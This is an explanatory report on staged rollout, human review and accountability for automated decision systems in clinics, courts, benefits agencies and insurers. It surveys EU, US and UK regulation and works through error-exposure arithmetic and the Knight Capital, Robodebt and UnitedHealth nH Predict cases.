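# Staged deployment, human review and accountability for AI in courts, healthcare and other regulated sectors

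## Staged deployment, human review and the rules that require them

Staged deployment means giving an AI system more cases or more independence in steps, each of which depends on the results of the last. Human review means that a person checks the system's output before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, insurers, banks and public agencies combine the two because software tends to make *correlated errors*, in which a single cause produces the same mistake in every similar case. A program with the wrong dose limit gets it wrong for every patient whose record fits the pattern, possibly in hundreds of clinics at once, whereas a doctor who misremembers the limit affects only her own patients until a pharmacist catches the error.

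### A repeat prescription

A patient has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years and asks her clinic for another three months' supply. Software compares the request with her record (the dose, the date of her last blood test, any new drug that might interact) and prepares a decision to renew, refuse, or send the request to a doctor. Utah has piloted roughly this kind of prescription renewal.

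The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. The clinic is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. European Commission guidelines of November 2026, summarised in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. A deployer doesn't need technical control over the system, so a clinic with no programmers still qualifies.

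At first, the software drafts each renewal and a doctor signs it before it goes out. The doctor's check is called *prior review*, and the whole arrangement is a *stage*. To begin the next stage, the clinic has to meet a written condition called a *gate*. A hypothetical gate might require that doctors have checked 2,000 drafts, corrected fewer than 20, and found no missed drug interaction. The clinic needs to write the gate before the results arrive, because a manager who has already promised the board a launch date would find almost any results good enough.

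In the next stage, the software might renew a short list of low-risk drugs by itself, while doctors read the renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy (*retrospective review*). If the clinic handles 400 renewals a day, the doctors will soon stop reading them all and turn to *sampling*, in which they read a random 20 to infer how the other 380 went. At every stage, the software also passes some requests to a doctor instead of deciding them, for instance when the blood test is missing or the patient has become pregnant. This is called *escalation*, and it works only for cases that the software flags as unusual. If the software misreads a request with full confidence, it does not pass that request to a doctor.

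### Three positions for a person

The term "human review" is vague, and organisations take comfort in that vagueness. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, criticises the standard policy sentence, "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." The sentence does not specify who reviews the output, what the reviewer sees, how long she has, or whether she can reject the output without penalty. It also does not specify when she reviews it, and that determines which harms she can still prevent.

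She may approve each output, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Only this one of the three positions lets a person stop every error before it reaches anyone. But at one minute per renewal, the clinic's 400 requests take six hours and forty minutes of a doctor's day, and a minute allows little checking. The Mondaq article makes the same point about authority, since a reviewer who must clear several hundred items by evening has the formal right to reject any of them but very little practical chance to do so.

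She may instead supervise, with power to intervene (a human *on* the loop). The system acts by itself while she watches the refusal rate, say, or the mix of drugs, and she can pause it. Here the question is how far the system gets between her looks. For a long task in which each step builds on the last, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a simple bound. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were. A run of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the supervisor wants that guarantee to stay at or above a target τ, the longest run she can allow between checks is

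L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

If each step is 95% reliable, the formula gives 13 steps for a target of 50% and two for a target of 90%. These numbers are illustrative. The formula applies to an AI agent that gathers records, fills in forms and sends letters in one sequence, but not to a queue of separate patients, where one wrong renewal does not cause the next. Li and colleagues add that checks belong before irreversible actions, regardless of where the formula places them. A clinic can cancel a prescription renewal, for example, until the pharmacist hands over the tablets.

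A reviewer may instead audit outputs after they have been used, checking either a sample or the full record. An audit cannot help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose, but it can reveal a pattern that no single case shows and give grounds for correcting the other cases. An auditor needs something outside the output to compare it with. Li and colleagues cite a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Even a careful reader would have had almost no chance of spotting it from the report alone, because the quotation had to be checked against the judgment.

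A single deployment can use all three positions at once: approval for opioids, supervision for blood-pressure tablets, and an audit of both every month.

### What makes a sector regulated

A shop that tests a new recommendation engine on its customers risks losing some sales. A clinic works under constraints that mostly don't apply to a shop.

A clinic needs a licence, and so do its doctors. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, just as a financial authority can withdraw a bank's permission to lend, so the people who sign off on software have a personal reason to care how it behaves. The clinic also owes its patients a duty of care, which requires it to act with reasonable competence, and buying software does not discharge that duty. Li and colleagues describe a related case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements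 after it misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare.

People affected by a decision often have a right of appeal. A claimant who loses a benefit can usually ask for reconsideration and then go to a tribunal, and a litigant can go to a higher court. Appeals are good at correcting single cases but much weaker against an error repeated across many cases. Many people never appeal, and those who do see only their own decision, so they have no way of knowing whether 3,000 others received the same wrong letter.

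That gap is one reason to have a supervisor who can intervene, such as a medicines agency, an insurance commissioner or a banking authority. It can demand records across all cases, fine the firm, or order it to stop. Courts are an exception because judicial independence rules out an outside agency with power over judgments. They therefore rely more on appeals and on rules that judges make for themselves.

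### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties, including designing for human oversight under Article 14, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the annex's eight areas, which range from biometrics to the administration of justice. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must assess under the product laws listed in Annex I. In healthcare, these products are mainly medical devices.

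Five entries on the list of high-risk uses matter most to courts, health, finance and public services. Their wording is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services* give examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

| Entry in Annex III | High-risk use | Outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
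| 8(a) Courts | Helping a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply law to facts, as in drafting a judgment | Transcribing hearings; assigning cases by workload; checking court fees |
| 5(a) Public benefits and services, including healthcare | Evaluating eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming a benefit | Choosing which official will assess an application |
| 5(b) Credit | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud; valuing collateral |
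| 5(c) Life and health insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals | Managing health insurance claims |
| 5(d) Emergencies | Classifying emergency calls; prioritising patients in triage | Transcribing emergency calls |

An AI system can still be high-risk under the EU AI Act when a person makes the final decision. In the European Commission's view, a tool that only recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about an individual application. A chatbot that only looks up the applicant's age for the handler is not, because Article 6(3) exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The classification depends on how far the output shapes the decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) draws the same conclusion for employers from the Commission's draft guidance. The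 Act's preamble goes further for judges. Under *Recital 61*, AI may support a judge's decision-making power, but the final decision must remain a human activity.

A system that is not classed as high-risk can still harm people. An insurer's system for setting health premiums is high-risk, while its system for deciding whether to pay for an operation falls outside entry 5(c), although a wrongly refused claim could easily hurt the patient more than a wrongly priced policy. The European Commission also treats transcription as not high-risk, even where the transcript becomes part of the court file and an error in it may affect someone's rights.

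None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The change was made in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Prescription software that advises on treatment would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply to it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that both dates still stood as of 20 November 2026 and that they apply whether or not the standards are ready.

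A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can go on selling further units without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 that has never met those requirements, and providers have an incentive to make a first sale before the date. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

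Other parts of the Act already apply. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and since August 2026 people have had a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Sector supervisors also keep a role. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin, rather than the general AI authority, will oversee AI in regulated financial services.

### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Instead, existing regulators apply existing law. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device, state boards regulate doctors and pharmacists, state commissioners regulate insurers, and federal and state agencies regulate banks. Courts set rules for their own judges and lawyers.

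State legislatures have also passed AI laws. A trade group that opposes this patchwork counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count includes AI laws of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many apply to clinics or benefits offices. States also revise their laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a version that focuses on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

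As of early December 2026, no general federal law overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute. They can still affect state law. The Justice Department and the AI company xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

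The FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to a national standard, would not change the rules for most deployers. It covers only developers of very large models (those whose training takes more than 10^26 operations), and its savings clauses preserve state rules for deployers and users. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is now revising it to displace only weaker state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November, so her version may well be the one that advances. But a Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate on a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. For now, American hospitals and insurers have to comply with each state's rules separately.

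### The United Kingdom

Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act and relies on its existing regulators. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees software that qualifies as a medical device, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the English clinics and hospitals that use it. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervise banks and insurers. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law across all of these sectors. That law includes the right to contest a significant decision made by a machine without meaningful human involvement, and to have a person review it. Senior judges issue guidance on AI to the judiciary. This arrangement lets regulators who know a sector handle its questions, but it is weak when a system crosses sectors, because no single regulator oversees all of it.

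### The order of the work

Under any of these regimes, the clinic with its prescription software has much the same jobs to do, in roughly this order. It estimates how many patients a mistake could affect before anyone stops it, to decide which renewals the software may handle alone. It tests the software before anyone relies on it. Then it sets the stages and gates and works out how many reviewed cases each gate needs, which is often more than people expect. It designs the review so that doctors catch errors; a court must also decide where in a case to place the checks. Once the system is running, the clinic monitors it and keeps a way to stop it or return to the manual process. The clinic should also decide who is accountable for the result before the first renewal goes out.

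## Estimating how far an error spreads before it is stopped

Before it decides how much checking a system needs, an organisation can estimate the system's *exposure*, meaning the number of wrong decisions that take effect before someone stops the error. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

exposure = decisions per day × error rate × detection time in days

Detection time runs from the first wrong decision until the organisation stops or corrects the system. It therefore includes any time staff spend debating what to do after they discover the error.

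Suppose a caseworker decides 20 benefit claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and nobody notices for 90 days. She makes 36 wrong decisions. An automated system with the same error rate gets through far more claims in that time, as these made-up figures show:

| Who decides | Decisions per day | Error rate | Detection time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 20 | 2% | 90 days | 36 |
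| Automated system | 5,000 | 2% | 90 days | 9,000 |
| Automated system, faster detection | 5,000 | 2% | 3 days | 300 |
| Automated system, faster detection, 5% of claims | 250 | 2% | 3 days | 15 |

In this example, the agency gains much more from finding the error quickly than from buying a better model. Halving the error rate, which might take the provider a year, would still leave 4,500 wrong decisions after 90 days, while finding the error in three days would leave 300 with the same model.

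A fairer comparison is with the 250 caseworkers an agency would need to handle 5,000 claims a day. If they all got 2% of claims wrong for 90 days, they would also make 9,000 wrong decisions, so volume alone can't justify stricter controls for software than for caseworkers. One reason for stricter controls is that an agency can increase a system's load from 250 claims a day to 5,000 overnight, while hiring and training enough staff to do the same would take months, and some of the new staff would question the process. The more important reason is that software's mistakes tend to share a cause.

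### Why starting small can slow detection

The last row of the table assumes, perhaps too hopefully, that the agency still finds the error in three days when the system handles only 250 claims a day. Suppose the agency relies on complaints, one wrongly treated claimant in 50 complains, and a manager starts to look for a pattern after the sixth complaint. It takes about 300 wrong decisions to produce six complaints. At 5,000 claims a day the system makes 100 wrong decisions daily, so the manager reacts after three days. At 250 claims a day it makes five, so she reacts after 60 days. The agency has harmed about 300 people in both cases, so the cautious rollout has slowed the harm without reducing it.

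A small rollout does help when the delay in finding an error depends on elapsed time rather than the number of cases. If claimants typically appeal a month after a wrong refusal, the agency waits a month at any volume, but at 5% of the volume it makes a twentieth as many wrong refusals in that time. A small rollout helps even more if the agency uses the low volume to check every claim. A few reviewers can read 250 claims a day but not 5,000, so they have a chance to catch the first five errors on the first day.

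Rare errors are still a problem. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 turns up every second day on average at full volume, but only every 40 days at 5% of that volume. A month-long stage could easily miss it, and the agency needs a sample-size calculation to know how much evidence a month with no detected faults provides.

### Correlated error

If a system's mistakes are scattered at random, an agency with 5,000 claims a day and a 2% error rate will make about 100 wrong decisions a day, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Suppose instead that each new version of the system has a 2% chance of containing a fault that spoils every claim. The average over many versions is still 100 wrong decisions a day, but on average 49 versions in 50 make no mistakes and the other makes 5,000 a day until someone stops it. If faults take three days to detect, a manager who puts the average into the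 exposure formula will prepare for 300 wrong decisions, when a faulty version would make 15,000. She should also run the formula with the error rate of a plausible bad version.

A fault usually affects one kind of claim. A system might be wrong about nearly all people with two employers and right about everyone else, with an overall error rate of only 2%. A claimant it wrongly refuses would get the same answer if she applied again, whereas if a caseworker had refused her, a different caseworker might have approved her claim.

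People make correlated errors too. A wrong sentence in a training manual will mislead all 250 caseworkers. But caseworkers meet claimants and talk to each other, so one of them may well question it, whereas software keeps applying a wrong rule until a person changes it.

The error can also spread across organisations. A clinic that renews 400 prescriptions a day with a 2% error rate and takes three days to detect the problem has an exposure of 24 incorrect renewals. If 300 such clinics use the same software, the provider's exposure is 7,200, but each clinic sees only its own 24 and may attribute them to chance. The provider is often in the best position to recognise the pattern, if clinics report their errors to it.

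Exposure also doesn't measure what happens after a wrong decision. When a benefits system wrongly records an overpayment, another program prints a debt notice. If the claimant doesn't answer, perhaps because she has moved, the agency passes the debt to a collection firm or takes it out of her tax refund. The staff who handle these later steps see a debt on file and have no particular reason to doubt it. One wrong number has caused several harms, and to undo them the agency has to correct the records of every organisation that received the number.

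### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software flooded the market with orders that no customer had placed, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

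The fault was in a router, a program that took a customer's order (the "parent") and split it into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight had stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.

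Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. The stages were of little use as a test, because the exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August and the servers presumably had no orders under it to process before then. The new code came into use everywhere on the same morning.

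When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, and other investors trading those shares got better or worse prices than they should have.

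From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had an hour and a half to act, twice as long as the incident lasted. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees noticed a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders. Knight also had no automatic firm-wide trading limit that would have blocked them.

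The technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Their guess was understandable, since the trouble had started after the new code went in. But a *rollback*, a return to the previous version, is safe only if the previous version is safe, and here it contained the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a crude instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would probably have saved a great deal of money.

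Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a disaster drill. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The firm later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Robodebt: more than three years

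Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a formal public inquiry, examined it and published its *Report* (2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reprints much of the report's overview, which describes how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

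For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax records, and its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for pay details. Under Robodebt, the department left most of this work to recipients. It sent them letters asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread their reported earnings evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

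A made-up case shows the problem with averaging annual income across fortnights. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages to A$500 a fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. Robodebt's 10% penalty brings the debt to A$2,860. She actually owes nothing, because the law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. Averaging gives that figure reliably only for people with steady pay, and people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have it.

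The results of the department's 2015 pilots should have worried it. Only about 40% of the people it contacted responded, so it could expect to use averaging on most of the rest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, averaging produced errors in 95% of cases in the pilots, mostly overstating the debt. Nobody evaluated the pilots properly before the full launch in September 2016. The last part of the limited release had involved around 1,000 people. After the launch, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, contacting as many people in a week as its officers had formerly reviewed in a year.

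The department also deliberately made it harder to reach a person by leaving the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, to push people towards the website. Some letters went to old addresses, and when people did not reply, the software applied averaging. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

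The department then passed wrong debts on to collection agencies. It first told a Senate inquiry that it referred about 10% of debts, and later said around 20%. Evidence published by the Parliament of Australia put the share at 42% for debts raised between July 2016 and February 2017. The department seems to have had a poor idea of how many debts it had passed on. The Royal Commission later recommended that, unless a law expressly allows it, the agency should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, which would stop the error from spreading at the first step.

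The department and the government had plenty of chances to stop:

- In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging.
- In December 2016 and January 2017 the press was full of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main welfare council wrote to the minister about them. Ministers defended the scheme.
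- In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the system raised accurate debts on the available information. Department employees had contributed a good deal to that report, and ministers then used it to answer critics.
- Members of the appeals tribunal set aside debts because an average can't prove what someone earned. The department followed their directions in those individual cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so other recipients couldn't learn from them.
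- In August 2018 an outside law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, reached the same conclusion while two recipients' cases were before the Federal Court. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone.

About 38 months passed between the full launch and that announcement, and the public knew of the problem after four. Better monitoring could have shortened those four months, but not the other 34, when the government failed to act on what people already knew. If it had stopped in January 2017, it would have had to put things right for roughly 100,000 people. It eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The two head counts have different bases,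 so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the harm came after the warnings. Information Age gives a still larger figure, 526,000, for everyone who received a debt notice.

The robodebt scheme is still costing the government money. A class action in 2020 brought A$112 million in compensation, and lawyers reopened the matter after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. It also reports that the inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme. A judge approved the settlement in June 2026. It covers about 125,000 people, or A$3,800 each on average. The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News'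 *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains that the government also plans a law so that the compensation doesn't count as income and reduce anyone's benefits.

### What carries over to AI systems

Knight's router followed fixed instructions and Robodebt's central calculation was a division, so neither can be used to estimate how often a modern AI system, such as a language model or a diagnostic program, makes mistakes. Both are useful evidence of what organisations do after an automated system has gone wrong, and there is little reason to expect an agency to respond better because the system has learned its rules from data. Michigan's MiDAS, which produced false fraud accusations against unemployment claimants, is a similar case.

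People chose the averaging rule used in Robodebt, so automation was not the only cause of the harm. Officers ordered to apply the rule by hand would also have raised wrong debts, but at a rate of about 20,000 a year, and the old procedure required them to ask the recipient and the employer first. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, which seems right.

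Errors are harder to find and trace in a modern system than they were in Robodebt. Lawyers could see the flaw in averaging in 2014, before the software had produced any debts, because the rule fits in one sentence. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and for Robodebt that might have been enough. A neural network can't be reduced to a rule like that, and an outsider would learn much more from testing it than from reading it. It is also harder to say who was affected. With a fixed rule, everyone whose debt rests on averaging has the same problem, whereas a language model may treat two people with identical circumstances differently because they worded their letters differently.

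### Human error and the cost of delay

Supporters of faster deployment can point out that human decisions are also flawed. Two caseworkers may disagree about the same file, and one of them may be stricter on a Friday afternoon. Many agencies don't know how often their staff are wrong, because they don't give the same file to two people and compare the answers. A machine's measured 2% error rate can then look unacceptable even if the human rate, which no one has measured, is 4%. An agency should measure both rates before drawing any conclusion.

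A uniform error is also easier to find and reverse. Once the Australian government gave in, it could identify every debt that rested on averaging and refund or cancel them all. The 250 caseworkers' 9,000 mistakes, by contrast, have hundreds of different causes and are scattered among 450,000 decisions, so the agency would have to reopen every file to find them all. This advantage of software applies mainly to harms that money can repair. A refund in 2020 did not undo years of stress or bring back anyone who had died, and finding a prescribing error does not undo the harm to a patient who has already taken the wrong drug.

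The strongest argument for speed is that waiting also harms people, who are hard to see because no system ever made a decision about them. A rough calculation can include them. Suppose caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong and a new system, if it works as tested, gets 2% wrong. An agency that gives the system only 250 of its 5,000 daily claims for 30 days leaves the other 4,750 a day to caseworkers, and so makes 2,850 more wrong decisions than it would have made with a full launch. Now suppose the system has a hidden fault, gets 20% wrong, and the agency needs 30 days to discover this. A full launch would cause 24,000 more wrong decisions than the caseworkers would have made. The small stage would cause 1,200 more, which is 22,800 fewer than the full launch.

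Whether to start small therefore depends on the probability *p* of such a fault. The stage is worth its cost if *p* × 22,800 is larger than (1 − *p*) × 2,850, which is true when *p* is above one in nine. The number of claims and the length of the stage cancel out, and only the gain and the loss per claim matter:

break-even *p* = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 2 ÷ (2 + 16) ≈ 11%

An agency confident that the risk was below that threshold would, on these numbers, do better to launch to everyone at once. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a wrong decision caused by the fault is five times as bad as an ordinary one, for instance because it leads to debt collectors, the threshold falls to about 2%. If the low volume slows detection to 60 days and the stage has to last that long, it rises to about 21%. Close review at the start can speed up the launch as well as limit harm. If reviewers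 read all 250 claims a day and find the fault in three days, the stage can end then and is worth having for any risk above roughly 1%.

The calculation also treats every wrong decision as equal, no matter who suffers it. In Robodebt, the people who bore the errors had nothing to gain from speed. The debts were years old, and the savings went to the government, which expected A$1.7 billion over five years from the wider package of measures. By contrast, if a clinic has a two-week backlog of prescription renewals, some of its patients will run out of tablets while it waits, and it should count them when it decides how long the first stage will last.

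## Deciding which decisions the system may make alone

The exposure formula counts one wrong decision whether a clinic gives a wrong dose or a court rejects a document with the wrong margins. To decide what software may do by itself, an organisation has to look at how each kind of mistake affects people. It also has to be specific about the task. "Handling claims" includes reading a form, checking the policy, approving, refusing and setting an amount. An insurer can give some of these tasks to software and leave the rest to its staff.

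### Four tests

The obvious test is how much harm a wrong decision would do, both usually and in the worst plausible case. Renewing a blood-pressure tablet that a patient no longer needs usually does little harm, but some of these drugs can injure the fetus if the patient has become pregnant.

The organisation should also ask whether anyone can reverse the decision's effects. An insurer can refund money later, but it can't give back six weeks of physiotherapy that a patient missed after breaking her leg, because by then the muscle has wasted.

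A less obvious test is whether the person affected would notice an error, since complaints can't reveal one nobody has spotted. Loan applicants know when a bank has refused them, but a customer whose insurer sets his premium 15% too high has nothing to compare it with.

The last consideration is whether the decision needs judgement or only a rule. Checking that a court filing has a case number needs only a rule. Deciding whether a frail patient can manage at home needs judgement, because it depends on her stairs, her husband and how confused she gets at night. The test is whether the underlying law or medicine comes down to a rule. It isn't enough that a programmer can write one, because that rule may differ from the law, as Robodebt's income averaging did.

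One bad answer can be enough reason to keep a person in charge, so averaging the four answers would be a mistake. A bail decision, for example, doesn't become suitable for software just because the defendant is sure to notice it.

| Task | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Would the person notice? | Judgement or rule? | What software may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewal | Usually minor, occasionally severe | Until the patient takes the tablets | A refusal, yes; a wrong dose, perhaps not | Mostly rules, for a stable patient | Renew drugs on a short list |
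| Treatment denial | Often severe | Money, yes; lost recovery, no | She sees the refusal but may not know it is wrong | Judgement | Nothing; a clinician decides |
| Filing-format check | Minor, unless a deadline passes | Yes, if the filer can resubmit | Yes, at once | Rule | Accept the document or return it |
| Bail recommendation | Severe in both directions | No | He sees the result, but perhaps not the score behind it | Judgement | Collect facts for the judge |

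The short list for renewals is important, and Utah excluded some medicines from its pilot. The filing check is safe only if the court keeps the original filing date when the software returns a document. Otherwise, a missing page number in a document filed on the last day of a limitation period could end someone's case.

Bail decisions are hard partly because only one kind of mistake is visible. If a judge releases a man who then commits a robbery, people learn of it, but if she detains a man who would have come to court as promised, nobody finds out. A system trained or judged on visible mistakes will therefore tend towards detention. Courts also face legal limits on delegating such decisions.

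### Software may approve but not refuse

As in the renewal row, the answer often differs between approving and refusing a request. Several American states and the federal Medicare programme have therefore adopted versions of a rule under which software may approve a request or queue it for a person, but only a person may refuse it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes the same rule for software that ranks households for humanitarian aid.

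The usual justification is that the two mistakes harm different parties. A wrong refusal harms one patient or claimant, who is often ill or short of money and then has to prove the mistake. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer or agency money, but it employs auditors and may be able to recover the payment. Refusals also need more checking than approvals when the organisation saves money by refusing.

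The rule also requires fairly little staff time. Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans who are 65 or older or have a disability, and private insurers run a version called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that a doctor must get the plan's approval before treating the patient. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter critical of insurers, reports that the plans made nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. At ten minutes each, clinicians could read every denial in about 530,000 hours, the work of roughly 300 full-time staff for the whole industry. They would also have to read the requests that software couldn't approve but a clinician would, so the true number is higher, though still far below what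 it would take to read all 50 million.

The rule is weakest where an approval can hurt someone, such as a patient who is given the wrong tablets or a useless operation. Approvals can also become very expensive. Skin substitutes are dressings for wounds that won't heal. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites a finding by the health research organisation KFF that Medicare's average spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. If software approves any request that contains the right phrases, suppliers have an incentive to learn them. An organisation should let software approve requests only where a wrong approval would itself pass the four tests, and should audit a sample of the approvals.

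A long queue can also have the same effect as a refusal. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day, software approves 700 immediately, and reviewers have time for 280 of the other 300. The backlog grows by 20 a day. After 100 working days, 2,000 patients are waiting, and a new request takes about seven working days to reach a reviewer. The insurer can truthfully announce that most patients get an answer within seconds. But the patients whom the software didn't approve have to wait, and some of them will give up, pay for the treatment themselves or get worse.

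When a budget is fixed, a low ranking can deny people help even without any delay. If an aid agency can afford to help 1,000 households and software ranks 3,000, those near the bottom get nothing, even though the software has rejected no one. Nowak cites the Novissi cash programme in Togo, which used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of those eligible. The government's geographic alternatives would have missed between 55% and 67%, so the software was not obviously the worse choice. But a rule against automatic rejection would have done little for the households the software missed.

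A time limit helps with the slow queue if it triggers a default action when it expires. For a low-risk treatment, the insurer could approve the request automatically. For a drug that needs a blood test first, a clinic could issue a week's supply, so the patient doesn't run out but also isn't committed to three months of a dose that may be wrong.

### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The best-known dispute over software and refusals of coverage concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought the program's maker, naviHealth, in 2020. Patients and patients' estates sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone in the same position in a class action.

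Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and that UnitedHealth stops paying when the predicted days run out, whatever the patient's doctors advise. It also alleges, citing the news site STAT, that the company set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed staff who deviated. If that is true, it hardly matters who signs the denial, because 1% of a 20-day prediction is under five hours, which leaves a reviewer no room for judgement.

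The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

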